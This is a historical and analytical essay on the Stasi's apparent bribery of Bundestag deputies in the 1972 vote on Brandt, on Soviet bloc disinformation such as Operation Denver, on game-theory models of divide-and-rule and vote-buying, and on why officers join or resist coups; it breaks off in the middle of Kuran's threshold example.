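In 1969 Willy Brandt's Social Democrats (SPD) formed a West German government with the smaller Free Democrats (FDP). Together they held 254 of the 496 voting seats in the Bundestag, five more than an absolute majority. Brandt sought better relations with the Communist states, a policy known as Ostpolitik, and in 1970 he signed treaties with the Soviet Union and Poland. The opposition Christian Democrats (CDU) and their Bavarian ally, the CSU, largely saw the treaties as a surrender of German interests.

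East Germany wanted Brandt to stay in office because it hoped for a treaty of its own and for international recognition. Suckut (2010) documents the Stasi's earlier warnings that Ostpolitik would corrode the Eastern bloc. Moscow rejected these warnings, and the Stasi and the party leadership eventually adopted the Soviet line.

By April 1972 Brandt had lost his majority. Several deputies had gone over to the opposition, which now had 246 members. A Free Democrat, Wilhelm Helms, left his party on 23 April, and he and two FDP colleagues promised to vote for the opposition leader, Rainer Barzel. Their votes would bring Barzel to exactly the 249 he needed, and he also hoped for the vote of one dissident Social Democrat.

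According to Deutschlandmuseum's *Chancellor Brandt remains in office*, the Bundestag could dismiss a chancellor only by electing a successor with an absolute majority of its members, because West Germany's constitution required an alternative government to be ready first. Barzel therefore needed 249 votes to replace Brandt, who needed none himself, and an abstention hurt Barzel as much as a vote against him.

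The ballot was secret, and most coalition deputies stayed in their seats. Barzel received 247 votes, with ten against and three abstentions. Grau writes in *Auf der Suche nach den fehlenden Stimmen 1972* ("In Search of the Missing Votes of 1972") that if Helms and the two Free Democrats kept their word, at least two members of the CDU or CSU must have deserted their own candidate.

### Who paid, and whom

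There had been talk of bribery for weeks. The historian Daniela Muenkel, using Stasi files, describes a conversation on 24 March between Brandt's adviser Egon Bahr and Hermann von Berg, an East German go-between who reported to the Stasi. By von Berg's account, they discussed buying deputies, and Bahr said the government had seriously considered it but decided against it because the opportunities were traps. On 25 April another East German envoy, Michael Kohl, apparently offered help with buying votes. Kohl's side recorded that Bahr thanked him and declined, and that the opposition was offering half a million marks for votes. In 2013 Bahr told Muenkel that he remembered no such conversations with von Berg.

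A year after the vote, Julius Steiner, a former CDU deputy, told the magazine *Der Spiegel* that he had abstained. He first said he had wanted to save the treaties. In June 1973, according to N.Z.P.A.-Reuter's *BUNDESTAG VOTE Bribe admission reported*, he also admitted taking 50,000 marks from a leading Social Democrat. He accused Karl Wienand, the SPD's parliamentary manager, who denied it. The press discovered that Steiner had paid 50,000 marks into a Bonn bank the day after the vote and had bought three cars.

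A committee of inquiry met 49 times, heard 50 witnesses and could not establish who had paid Steiner. Wolfgang Schäuble, who believed that Wienand had paid him, wrote a minority opinion in the Bundestag report. In 1977 a Bonn court fined Steiner 1,500 marks because his story of how Wienand had handed over the money was false.

Markus Wolf, who had run the Stasi's foreign intelligence branch, offered another explanation in his 1997 memoirs. He wrote that he had provided 50,000 marks to win Steiner's vote, and that Steiner was already a paid source, though a mediocre one. Wolf added that if Wienand had also paid Steiner, then Steiner had collected twice. Brandt's widow recalled Brandt saying much the same when he heard the news on television. A court convicted Wienand in 1996 of working for the Stasi, though prosecutors could show contacts that were clearly secret only from 1976.

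Steiner accounts for one missing vote. Grau goes through the other suspects.

| Deputy | Grounds for suspicion | Grounds for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Leo Wagner (CSU) | Heavy debts, and 50,000 marks from an unknown source in 1972 | No clear proof of a bribe |
| Ingeborg Geisendörfer (CSU) | *Der Spiegel* reported in 1978 that she admitted not voting for Barzel | She denied having said so and won an injunction; nobody alleged a payment |
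| Wilhelm Helms (formerly FDP) | He wavered in public before the vote | No firm sign that he abstained |

Wagner is the most likely of the three to have taken money. Muenkel thinks that a journalist working for the Stasi probably approached him. Wagner also presented the opposition's request for the inquiry to the Bundestag in 1973, years before anyone publicly connected him with East Germany.

The claim that the Stasi saved Brandt depends on the second vote. Steiner's vote alone would have brought Barzel to 248, and he would still have lost. Stasi-Mediathek, the Stasi archive's online collection, states flatly that the ministry bribed two deputies. The publisher of *Der Desinformant*, a memoir by the retired officer Kopp, presents him as the man who bought the second vote. Grau says only that Steiner took a bribe and that Wagner's way of life suggests that he was the second deputy, which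 fits the evidence better.

Early evidence for the larger claim comes from the East German leader, Erich Honecker. On 11 or 12 May 1972 he told his Romanian counterpart, Nicolae Ceauşescu, that his side had taken "certain measures" to support Brandt shortly before the vote. He called it grotesque that East Germany should be the Brandt government's strongest helper. Honecker said this a year before the scandal broke, so he was not claiming credit on the basis of press reports. However, he did not name a deputy or mention a sum of money.

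### What two votes were worth

Brandt did not have time for a campaign to save him through public opinion. The next regular election was more than a year away, and on 23 April the CDU had won 52.9 per cent in the state election in Baden-Württemberg. He had a great deal of popular support, and Rother's *»Willy Brandt muss Kanzler bleiben!«* is devoted to the mass protests against the motion. But the protesters could not vote in the Bundestag, where Barzel's majority depended on one or two deputies. Theorists later worked out when such decisive votes are cheap to buy.

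The consequences were large relative to the money spent, which was 100,000 marks if both payments of 50,000 were made. The Bundestag ratified the Moscow and Warsaw treaties on 17 May. In November Brandt called on voters to endorse his policy, and the SPD won 45.8 per cent, its best result ever. The two German states signed a treaty in December. In 1973 alone, 47 countries recognised East Germany, and both states joined the United Nations that September.

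The Stasi was only partly responsible for this. Brandt's majority had shrunk because West German deputies disagreed about Ostpolitik, and without that disagreement a foreign service would have had nothing to exploit. Steiner only had to hand in a blank ballot, which did not require him to adopt East Germany's view of the world. The result did not restore Brandt's majority, and the next day the Bundestag rejected his office's budget in a 247–247 tie.

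A Barzel victory would not necessarily have ended the treaties either. Bahr advised the East Germans to give Barzel nothing before the next election if he won, since that would help the SPD. Barzel would have governed with a majority of one. The missing votes clearly kept Brandt in office that day, but it is much less clear that Ostpolitik depended on them.

Two years later another insider, the East German agent Günter Guillaume, undid the achievement. He had joined the SPD in 1957 and worked his way into Brandt's office, and his arrest in April 1974 led to Brandt's resignation on 6 May. Wolf wrote in his diary that his service, after years of plotting against Brandt, had brought him down by accident when it no longer wanted to. Guillaume's reports had not been especially good. Of nineteen that the Stasi graded, it rated fourteen as being of medium value and five as valuable. Muenkel concludes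 that the affair harmed East Germany more than Guillaume had helped it.

### AIDS and the missiles

On 17 July 1983 the Indian newspaper *Patriot*, a known outlet for the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, printed an anonymous letter from a supposed American scientist. The letter claimed that military researchers at Fort Detrick in Maryland had created the virus that causes AIDS, and that similar work in Pakistan might bring the disease to India. According to East Carolina University's *Operation Denver* (2023), the article did not achieve its aim, and the next attempt came two years later.

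In September 1985 the KGB told Bulgarian intelligence by telegram that it had begun a series of active measures to spread abroad the story that AIDS came from American biological weapons research. The Wilson Center's *Operation “Denver”* includes the telegram and a Stasi plan from the following year, whose aims included strengthening anti-American feeling worldwide and stirring political controversy inside the United States. The campaign's main text was a pseudo-scientific study by Jakob Segal, a retired East Berlin biologist, and his wife Lilli. A brochure containing the study circulated at a summit of non-aligned countries in Zimbabwe in 1986, and newspapers in Africa and India took up the claim. In 1987 Dan Rather reported the accusation on the CBS Evening News without asking the American government for a reply.

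The KGB added Fort Detrick to a story that people were already telling about AIDS, much as the conquerors of Mexico and Bengal had used grievances they found on arrival. In The MIT Press Reader's *Lessons From Operation “Denver,” the KGB’s Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign*, the historian Douglas Selvage points out that some gay Americans were blaming their government for AIDS by 1983, and that some Black Americans came to believe similar theories. Black Americans had reason to distrust the government, because from 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service had observed Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, without giving them effective treatment.

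The campaign succeeded in spreading its story, and Selvage thinks it exceeded its planners' expectations. It is less clear what the Soviet Union gained. American officials exposed the operation, and the resulting backlash put pressure on Moscow to restrain it. The clearest case of a government acting on such beliefs came after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and it did not serve the aims of the people who had launched the story. Thabo Mbeki, South Africa's president from 1999 to 2008, read AIDS conspiracy theories on the internet, including the Fort Detrick story, and his government delayed effective drugs. Selvage cites an estimate that the delay contributed to as many as 300,000 deaths.

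The campaign against NATO's missiles had a definite aim, so its failure is easier to see. In December 1979 NATO decided to station 572 American medium-range missiles in Western Europe from 1983 unless talks with Moscow made them unnecessary. Soviet and East German agencies supported the opposition with money and publicity, partly through the World Peace Council. Wolf later said that the Stasi had also helped fund Generals for Peace, a group of retired NATO officers. Hundreds of thousands of people marched in Bonn, London and other cities in October 1983. Most needed no prompting from Moscow, since they lived in the countries where the missiles would be based and a nuclear war might begin.

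In March, West German voters gave Helmut Kohl, who supported deployment, a secure majority. The Bundestag approved deployment on 22 November by 286 votes to 226, and the first missiles began to arrive the next day. The protests did influence one important group of insiders, the SPD. Its own chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, had promoted the original decision, but the party came out against deployment days before the vote. By then it was in opposition. An earlier campaign against the neutron bomb had looked more successful because President Carter postponed production in 1978, though he had doubts of his own.

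The margins in the 1972 and 1983 votes were very different, so comparing them does not show that bribing insiders works and mass campaigns do not. About thirty deputies would have had to change sides to stop the missiles in 1983, so two bribes would have achieved no more than the marches did.

### Officers as judges of their own work

Historians know much of this from the people who ran the operations, who had reasons to exaggerate. In 1987 the KGB told the Bulgarians that the AIDS campaign was going well, but it judged this by how widely its version of events had spread. Wolfgang Mutz, deputy head of the Stasi's active measures division, told the Bulgarians that his service had drawn Segal to the subject, while Segal always maintained that he had begun on his own. The Stasi also claimed to have secretly helped pay for a West German television film about the theory, but the film's two makers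 strenuously deny this. The officers who heard these claims could not easily check them.

Former officers' memories can also be wrong. Günter Bohnsack, who had served in the division, co-wrote a book in 1992 that confirmed the payment to Steiner. He also said that the AIDS operation was codenamed "Infektion", and journalists around the world repeated the name, but Selvage and his colleague Christopher Nehring found only "Denver" in the files. Bohnsack's office had not been directly involved in that operation. The mistake is trivial, but it is a reason not to rely on his word alone about 1972.

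The available archives cannot settle most of these questions. About 90 per cent of the files of the Stasi's foreign intelligence branch disappeared in 1989 and 1990, and the KGB's foreign intelligence archive has never been open to researchers. The best substitute is material that Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist, secretly copied and brought to Britain in 1992. His notes identified real agents and operations, but outsiders cannot check them against the originals, and the notes often record what officers in the field chose to tell Moscow. According to the book he wrote with the historian Christopher Andrew, the KGB counted 5,510 articles it had planted in the Indian press in 1975, but Indira Gandhi, whom Moscow supported, lost the election two years later. Rid's history, *Active Measures* (2020), adds interviews with retired officers, who have an interest in protecting their reputations.

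Officers could also play down their influence when it suited them. A week after Brandt resigned, the Stasi sent East Germany's leaders a fifteen-page report that gave Guillaume a minor part in Brandt's fall and stressed his character, his private life and the divisions in his party. The report was self-serving, but Muenkel considers its list of causes close to the truth.

The evidence for the 1972 operation is better than for the others because some of it does not come from intelligence officers. The Bundestag published the vote count, Steiner confessed, and his bank recorded the deposit. It is therefore about as certain as such things can be that he sold his abstention, but the evidence that East Germany bought it comes mainly from Wolf and his former colleagues. According to CEPA's *War Without End*, their successors in Moscow still have no fixed standard for judging such work and often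 treat the attention an operation attracts as if it were the result.

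## How theorists modelled divide-and-rule, 1991–2011

From the early 1990s, economists and legal scholars studied what has to be true for a couple of votes to be both decisive and cheap to buy, mostly with firms, legislators and taxpayers in mind. Their theories cannot establish who paid Julius Steiner in 1972.

Posner, Spier and Vermeule thought people used the maxim too loosely, and in *Divide and Conquer* (2010) they tried to distinguish the mechanisms behind it. Alder and Wang, in *Divide and Rule* (2014), summarise that paper's two conditions for the strategy: a single actor faces several others, and it deliberately exploits their difficulty in acting together. A ruler who merely benefits from a quarrel among enemies does not meet the second condition. The tactics include cutting communication, paying bribes, imposing penalties and generating distrust. A divider can also shorten the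 time that people expect to deal with one another, or put people with different interests in the same group.

### Three ministers

The Stag Hunt is a game based on a story by Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. They all prefer the stag, yet a hunter who doubts his companions will hunt a hare.

In a political version with invented numbers, three ministers are deciding whether to resist a ruler. Each gets 5 if all three resist. A minister who resists gets 0 if either of the others complies, and one who complies gets 2 whatever the others do. If a minister believes both colleagues will resist with probability p, resisting is worth 5p to him, so he resists only if p is above 0.4. "All resist" and "all comply" are both stable, because no minister gains by being the only one to change.

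The ruler can break the coalition by paying one minister slightly more than 3 to comply. That minister then gets more than 5 in total, which is more than he could get by resisting. If his two colleagues know of the payment, they can no longer hope to win, so they also comply and get 2 each.

The ruler can get the same result without paying anybody. Suppose each minister thinks his two colleagues are each 65 per cent likely to resist, independently of each other. The chance that both will resist is then 0.65 × 0.65, or about 0.42, which is high enough for him to resist too. If a rumour lowers his estimate for each colleague to 60 per cent, the chance falls to 0.36, which is too low, and he complies even though his opinion of the ruler hasn't changed.

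Penalties work in a similar way. If the ruler takes 4 from anyone who joins a failed revolt, a minister will resist only if p is above two thirds. If the penalty deters everyone, the ruler spends nothing on it because he never has to impose it.

These results depend heavily on the coalition needing all its members. If two of the three ministers are enough, a minister who resists needs only one colleague to join him. When each colleague is 60 per cent likely to join, the chance that at least one does is 84 per cent. Buying one minister still leaves two who can win. If there are nine ministers and all must resist, each has to think every colleague about 89 per cent likely to join. Barzel's coalition was close to this position in 1972, with almost no votes to spare.

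One objection is that ministers can talk to each other. All three prefer joint resistance, and a minister who plans to comply gains nothing by pretending he will resist, so his colleagues have some reason to believe him. But if the ruler rewards informers, he can gain by pretending. Talking is also dangerous if the police are listening, as it was for the Russians who confided in the Trust.

### Buying a member and spreading distrust

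Posner and colleagues treat bribery and the sabotage of communication as ways to prevent the same cooperation, but the two methods have different requirements. A divider who bribes needs money, a recipient who expects to be paid, and a way to check that the recipient has done his part. With these, he can break up even a group whose members trust each other completely. Someone who spreads distrust can affect several people at once without promising anything, but the effect depends on how close they already are to giving up on cooperation. If the ministers had started at 90 per cent trust, a fall to 85 would have made no difference.

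Distrust also makes bribery cheaper. A minister who is sure his colleagues will resist needs a bribe of more than 3 to desert them. If he puts the chance that they will resist together at 0.42, he expects only about 2.1 from resisting, so a bribe of a little over 0.1 is enough. Merely suspecting that a colleague has been bribed can make him desert without a bribe, because a 6 per cent chance that one of them has sold out lowers his estimate from 0.42 to below 0.4, the point at which resisting is no longer worthwhile.

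The ministers' example doesn't explain where their trust came from or why they would believe a rumour. The political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin had asked more generally why followers would accept false beliefs that serve their leaders but harm the followers themselves. Alder and Wang tried to answer this without assuming that anyone is gullible. In their model, two ethnic groups learn whether trade with each other is worthwhile by trading, and every good deal raises trust. War stops the trade and therefore the learning. The ruling elite wants to tax the trade, but if trust rises high enough, people in both groups will prefer to overthrow the elite and trade untaxed. At that point the elite starts a war, giving up some revenue to stay in power.

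The elite also fights when trust is very low. Its own people then support the fighting, because they expect little from trade and value the money the elite takes from the other group. Between these extremes there is a range of trust in which both the elite and its people prefer peace. This claim is more specific than the familiar one that rulers stir up hatred, but Alder and Wang support it with the histories of Rwanda and Yugoslavia, which they call anecdotal evidence.

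Dividing a population can also hurt the divider. In Brenton Kenkel's model, as Duck of Minerva described it, a conqueror who demands tribute generally does better when the population is united. But Kenkel's conqueror wants revenue, and a ruler who expects a revolution may reasonably accept less revenue to keep the population divided.

### Colleagues who will not be there next year

Posner and his co-authors also used the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each of two people does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. They have no reason to cooperate if they meet only once, but they may cooperate if they expect to deal with each other for years, because a betrayal now would end the benefits of cooperation later.

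Suppose two officials each get 3 a year while they protect each other from the ruler. An official who informs on the other gets 5 that year, but afterwards both inform and get 1 a year each. Let δ be the weight each gives to next year, reduced by the chance that they will no longer be working together. Protecting each other is worth 3/(1 − δ), and informing is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). The officials have reason to keep protecting each other only if δ is at least 0.5. A ruler who moves officials often enough can push δ below that level, even if the officials are perfectly patient.

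*Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier, 2003) describes two rulers who used divide-and-rule. Rafael Trujillo, who controlled the Dominican Republic from 1930 to 1961, made members of congress sign resignation letters when they took office. Between 1942 and 1947 there were 139 resignations from a lower house of 42 seats. Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled the Congo from 1965 to 1997, changed the membership of his party's Political Bureau a dozen times in its first decade. One of his foreign ministers, Nguza Karl-i-Bond, was sentenced to death for treason in 1977, became prime minister in 1979, was in exile by 1981 and was ambassador to the United States by 1985. With careers this insecure, officials had good reason to watch the president's moods rather than rely on their colleagues. The turnover also badly damaged the administration.

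The repeated game explains only when cooperation is possible, not when it will happen. Mutual betrayal remains stable however long the officials expect to serve. *Coordinating Resistance Through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui 2014) reports laboratory games in which leaders could take money from their subordinates. Repetition alone was far from enough to deter the leaders, and communication between the subordinates was critical. Cason and Mui later found much the same when groups rather than individuals made each decision.

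### A threat that the ruler need not carry out

Acemoglu and colleagues wanted to explain how Mobutu and Trujillo lasted for more than thirty years each while impoverishing or exploiting nearly everyone outside a small circle. In their model a ruler taxes two groups of producers and spends the money on himself. Neither group can remove him alone. In each period:

1. The ruler announces taxes and any handouts for each group.
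2. Either group may propose removing him. If neither does, his announced policy takes effect.
3. If one group proposes it, he makes a new offer to both.
4. The other group then chooses. If it joins the revolt, the ruler falls and the two groups share power permanently. If it refuses, he stays and the new offer takes effect for that period.

When one group proposes a challenge to the ruler, he taxes that group at the rate that raises the most revenue and does not tax the other group. He then gives the other group everything he has, including this revenue, income from natural resources and any foreign aid. He cannot credibly promise to be generous in later periods, so the payment has to be large enough to make up for the taxes that will follow.

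Suppose a group's situation is worth 4 per period without taxes and 1 under the heaviest useful tax. That tax brings the ruler 2, and the remaining 1 is lost because people work less. Suppose also that people value each period half as much as the one before, and that there is no income from natural resources. Democracy is then worth 4 + 2 + 1 and so on, for a total of 8. If the group sides with the ruler, it gets its own untaxed 4 and the 2 he takes from the proposers, then a further 1 in total from all later periods, when it is heavily taxed. The group joins the revolt because siding with the ruler is worth only 7.

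If the ruler also has foreign aid worth 2 in each period, his offer rises to 9 and the group stays loyal. The other group foresees this, so it never proposes a revolt. The ruler does not have to pay the bribe and can spend the aid on himself.

Even without aid, the ruler in this model stays in power by lowering taxes in advance until the other group would refuse to join a revolt. If hours worked rise in proportion to after-tax wages, as the model's equations allow, a tax of 50 per cent raises the most revenue, and he has to cut it to about 29. The threat to punish challengers matters most after this cut, because he can raise their taxes back to 50. When he already taxes everyone at the maximum, he cannot threaten them with a heavier tax, and only the offer to the other group protects him.

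Aid helps the ruler by increasing what he can offer. Patient people are harder to bribe because democracy's benefits come later. If people in the example valued each period at 0.6 of the one before, democracy would be worth 10 to them and his offer, even with aid, only 9.5. Income from natural resources increases the bribe but also makes democracy more attractive, so it helps the ruler only if people discount the future by half or more each period. Acemoglu and his co-authors think low productivity usually helps him too, because aid and resource income are then more effective.

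The effect of inequality is less clear. According to the paper's abstract, greater inequality between producers favours kleptocracy. In the main text and formal result, inequality makes kleptocracy less likely, because the more productive group has more to gain from democracy and is therefore harder to buy off. The paper suggests that powerful cattle owners in Botswana and sugar planters in Mauritius restrained their governments in this way. It also concedes in a footnote that if the ruler could wait until both groups had agreed to revolt before choosing which to buy off, he would choose the weaker one, and inequality might help him.

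Mobutu fits the model well because he had copper, diamonds and foreign aid, and ruled a country of about 200 ethnic groups. Trujillo fits it only in part. His country was poor when he took power and had no organised traditional elite, but it lacked large mineral deposits and received little aid.

An unused threat is very hard to test, because a country without revolts looks much the same whether people expect the ruler to outbid them, fear his police or support him. Trujillo had many opponents murdered and tortured, but the historian Richard Turits thought that the dictator's land grants also won him considerable support among peasants. The model also lets the ruler respond after one group makes a proposal and before the other answers. If the two groups could agree in secret and act together, he would have no time to buy off either one.

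*Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (Cason and Mui, 2015) tested how much communication helps subordinates resist a leader who takes from one of them and shares the proceeds with another. Joint resistance succeeded in 58 per cent of cases when the subordinates could write to each other freely, compared with 15 per cent when communication was more restricted. This is a large difference, particularly because the subordinate who shared the proceeds had money to lose by resisting. However, the laboratory setting favoured resistance because participants did not risk prison. In related experiments, leaders who could read the subordinates' messages used them to choose whom to exploit.

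### Five voters, each promised a fortune

The economist Ernesto Dal Bó showed in *Bribing Voters* (2007) that an outsider may be able to buy a committee's decision for almost nothing. Suppose five voters decide by majority on a measure that would cost each of them 10. The outsider promises each voter 10.01 if his yes vote is decisive, meaning that the measure passes with exactly three yes votes including his, and 0.01 if he votes yes but his vote is not decisive.

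| How many of the other four vote yes | Result for him if he votes no | Result for him if he votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | 0 | 0.01 |
| Two | 0 | 0.01 (loses 10, receives 10.01) |
| Three or four | −10 | −9.99 (loses 10, receives 0.01) |

Voting yes is slightly better in every row, so all five voters do it. Because the measure passes 5–0, nobody's vote is decisive and the outsider owes 0.05 in total, while the voters lose 50.

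The promise to decisive voters changes the result even though the outsider never has to pay it. If the outsider offered only 0.01 for any yes vote, the committee could still defeat the measure, with two members taking the money and the other three voting no because each knew that his yes vote would pass it. The larger promise rules out this outcome. Unlike the ministers, this committee is not protected by having votes to spare, because the outsider makes everyone an offer and ties each payment to how the others vote.

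This requires the outsider to see how each person voted. If the ballot is secret and the count is 4–1, all five can claim to have voted yes. The voters must also believe that he would pay just over 30 if the vote were 3–2, although he expects to pay almost nothing. Information about other people's choices is generally valuable in such schemes. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) compares two traditions of research on contracts and finds that tiny bonuses can guarantee everyone's cooperation if each person's reward depends on what the others visibly did, but that the guarantee is weaker if the reward depends only on his own action.

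Talking helps these voters less than it helped the ministers. They can all promise to vote no, but each still gains 0.01 by breaking his word. But almost any loyalty, shame or fear of exposure outweighs 0.01. If each member loses 3 in reputation by voting yes, whatever the result, the outsider has to pay slightly more than 3 per vote, or about 12 for four. Buying only three would cost about 39, because each voter would be decisive and want more than 13. Buying a spare fourth vote therefore saves the outsider money, though the total is no longer trivial.

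Dal Bó examined several such complications, including secret ballots and voters who care about how they themselves vote. The 1972 ballot was secret, so no one could use the cheap version of the scheme, which helps to explain why Steiner's abstention cost much more than a trivial sum.

### Contracts that shut out a rival

In the oldest of these models, from Eric Rasmusen, Mark Ramseyer and John Wiley's *Naked Exclusion* (1991), a monopolist faces a cheaper rival that needs a minimum number of customers to cover its fixed costs. The monopolist asks buyers to sign contracts promising not to buy from the rival. If enough sign, the rival stays out and everyone keeps paying the monopoly price. A buyer who expects the others to sign loses nothing by signing too, so he does it for a very small payment.

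That argument depends on each buyer expecting the others to sign. In a comment published in 2000, Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston corrected part of the analysis and showed that a monopolist who can offer buyers different terms doesn't need them to expect this. Suppose there are three buyers, each of whom would gain 10 from competition, and the monopolist needs two signatures to keep a rival out. Keeping it out is worth 24 to the monopolist. Paying all three buyers 10 each would cost 30, which is more than that, but paying only two of them costs 20 and leaves a profit of 4.

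The monopolist can do better still by approaching the buyers one at a time. The first buyer knows that if he refuses, the monopolist can afford to pay both of the others to sign. He will face the monopoly price either way, so he signs for almost nothing. The next buyer is in the same position, because the monopolist now needs only one more signature and can pay the last buyer 10 to get it. He also signs for almost nothing, and the two signatures keep the rival out.

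*Unraveling Coordination Problems* (2023) sets out the general method from later research. A planner ranks people and offers each one enough to take part if only those ranked above him do. Identical people therefore receive different amounts. The bribe to the ministers follows this method, giving one of them slightly more than 3 and the others nothing. Work by Marina Halac, Elliot Lipnowski and Daniel Rappoport showed that the planner can pay less if people do not know their rank.

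The model assumes that the rival makes no offers to the buyers, though it would often be willing to pay to enter the market. If it can bid for the same buyers, the monopolist can no longer get their signatures cheaply. In politics there is usually a rival bidder, and there may have been one in Bonn in 1972. The monopolist also could not play the buyers off against each other if they negotiated as a group. An agreement to refuse would work only if they could enforce it, because any buyer the monopolist paid would still profit from signing.

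### Wedges between states

In *Preventing Enemy Coalitions* (2011), the political scientist Timothy Crawford applied similar reasoning to alliances. In a wedge strategy, a state tries to prevent, break up or weaken a hostile alliance without sacrificing too much. It may turn an enemy's ally into its own ally or a neutral state, or keep a neutral state from joining the enemy. It may also reduce cooperation within the alliance without breaking it up.

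Crawford argued that the wedge strategies most likely to matter use selective accommodation, in which the divider offers concessions to one opponent while standing firm against another. Threatening every opponent is more likely to unite them. His cases were Britain's attempts to conciliate Italy in the late 1930s and Germany's agreement with the Soviet Union in August 1939. Britain recognised Italy's conquest of Ethiopia, but Italy still signed an alliance with Germany in May 1939. Italy stayed out of the war that September, then entered it on Germany's side in June 1940. Germany could offer Stalin territory in Poland and the Baltic, an offer Britain and France could not match, and he stayed out of the coalition against Hitler until Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941.

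In such cases, it is hard to separate the effect of the offer from what the target wanted anyway. Italy was badly prepared for war in 1939, and Stalin distrusted Britain and France. A state can also accept a concession and later join the enemy, as Italy did. Unlike the bribe in the ministers' game, a concession doesn't commit the recipient to anything, and it may strengthen a future opponent.

More recently, Che, Huang and Lim (2026), in *First They Came for the Others*, argued that a coalition may fail to form even when its members could coordinate. In their model, an attacker strikes one country, and a second decides whether to help. Fighting alone is worse than surrendering, but fighting together is better. The second country sees whether the first resists before it decides, so neither has to guess whether the other will fight. The second country stays out only because it doubts that it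 will be attacked next.

For example, suppose a country loses 10 if it is conquered and 2 if it fights, and joint resistance cuts the chance of conquest to 30 per cent. A second country that joins the fight then loses 5 on average, so it joins only if it thinks its own chance of being attacked later is above one half. Suppose also that the attacker's gain from each target is a random number between 0 and 1, and that it attacks the country offering the larger gain first. If each attack reduces the attacker's payoff by c, the chance that an attacker who finds the first country worth attacking will also want the second is (1 − c)/(1 + c). When c is 0.2, that chance is two thirds and the second country helps. When c is 0.5, it is one third and the second country stays out.

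A higher cost of aggression can therefore make division easier once an attack has taken place, because onlookers have more reason to believe that the attacker had a special motive. At c = 0.5, either division or joint resistance can occur in the model, depending on what each side expects. Joint resistance is possible because an attacker who expected it would strike only if it badly wanted both countries.

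Hitler presented the Sudetenland in 1938 as a limited grievance about ethnic Germans, and Russia presented Crimea in 2014 as a special case. Che and colleagues use both as illustrations, though Britain and France also had military reasons for caution in 1938. On their account, an attacker gains by making its first target look exceptional, while the target tries to show that others will be attacked next. A collective-defence treaty makes staying out worse for a bystander, but a non-aggression pact may reassure the bystander and leave the first victim without help. Protecting a third country can also weaken resistance, because the second country may become less willing to defend the first.

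## Why armies and elites stay loyal or break, 1945–2022

In the model by Che and colleagues, a country can see whether its neighbour is resisting before it decides whether to help. An army officer who hears gunfire near the presidential palace seldom knows what other commanders are doing. He may have only hours to decide whose orders to obey, and he can be killed for choosing wrongly.

### Joining the side that will win

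Naunihal Singh argued in *Seizing Power* (2014) that officers in a coup face a coordination problem, because each of them wants to end up on the same side as the rest. He rejected the common descriptions of a coup as a battle, which the stronger force wins, or as an election among officers, which the more popular side wins.

Singh used a game in which two people prefer different outcomes but both dislike ending up apart. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one commander prefers the government and another prefers the rebels. Each gets 3 if they end up together on the side he prefers, 2 if together on the other side, and 0 if they fight each other. The commander who prefers the government will join the rebels if he thinks his colleague is more than 60 per cent likely to do so. News that raises his estimate from 55 to 65 per cent will therefore make him switch sides, even though he still prefers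 the government.

Coup-makers seize the radio station because a private conversation changes what one officer believes, whereas a broadcast also tells him what everyone else has just heard. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017), which discusses Singh's book, stresses that for Singh the political case made on air mattered less than the impression of who had already won. In the Soviet Union in August 1991, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, but his side convinced the army and the public that troops were abandoning the plotters in large numbers. The plotters came to doubt their own soldiers and cancelled the attack on parliament. In WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, Singh credits the defeat of the 1981 Spanish coup to a television statement by King Juan Carlos, who wore his military uniform and medals.

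Singh collected data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, of which 238, or 51 per cent, succeeded. He also spent 300 hours interviewing participants in ten attempts in Ghana. He reported in Good Authority, a political science site, that the plotters had given little thought to how the public would react, and that officers rarely considered it when choosing sides. Coups were no more likely to fail in democracies or in countries with fast-growing economies, where he assumed governments were more popular. Growth is a crude measure of popularity, but Singh had no continuous polling to use instead.

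He found that coups led by generals succeeded more often than those led by junior officers, and attributed this to generals' control over orders and information. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) found a similar pattern in 477 attempts from 1950 to 2017, although it classified leaders by political position as well as rank. But generals command more troops, so the pattern also fits the idea that a coup is a battle.

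The Ghanaian interviews give more direct evidence of how officers chose sides. Officers told Singh that their political beliefs had little to do with their choice, and that they did not want to sacrifice their soldiers to a lost cause. In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), he described officers who feared a civil war and so backed the likely winner, even though they preferred the other side. But these explanations make the officers look good. Singh also met plotters who convinced him that they had acted against a president's abuses, but he later discovered that they had begun plotting years earlier.

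One of Singh's Ghanaian cases shows how hard it is to separate expectations from loyalty. In April 1967 Lieutenant Samuel Arthur led about 120 soldiers into Accra and seized the radio station. Senior officers hesitated, and Singh thought the coup nearly succeeded because the plotters controlled what others knew. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, Beth Rabinowitz objected that it collapsed when loyal mid-ranking officers confronted and arrested the plotters, so loyalty seems to have mattered more than messaging.

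Orbach bases his objections on cases outside Singh's sample. On 20 July 1944, German officers who might have joined the plot against Hitler backed away when they learned he was alive. In Tokyo in February 1936, rebel officers had sympathisers among the generals until the emperor ordered the army to suppress them. In Turkey in 2016, plotters held a major television station, but President Erdoğan reached the public through a telephone and crowds surrounded the tanks. The German and Japanese cases are easier to reconcile with Singh than Orbach suggests, because an officer who knew his colleagues revered the emperor could predict what they would do. Turkey is a more serious problem for Singh because it suggests that civilians can influence which side officers expect to win.

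### Opinions that nobody shows

In Singh's account, officers may join a side they dislike. The economist Timur Kuran studied why people keep supporting a government they dislike when they think everyone else will. He called this preference falsification, which means pretending to hold an opinion to avoid punishment or disapproval.

In *Now Out of Never* (1991), his article on the East European revolutions of 1989, Kuran gave each person a threshold, the share of the population that must be openly opposed before he joins them. His example has ten people with these thresholds, in per cent:

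0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100

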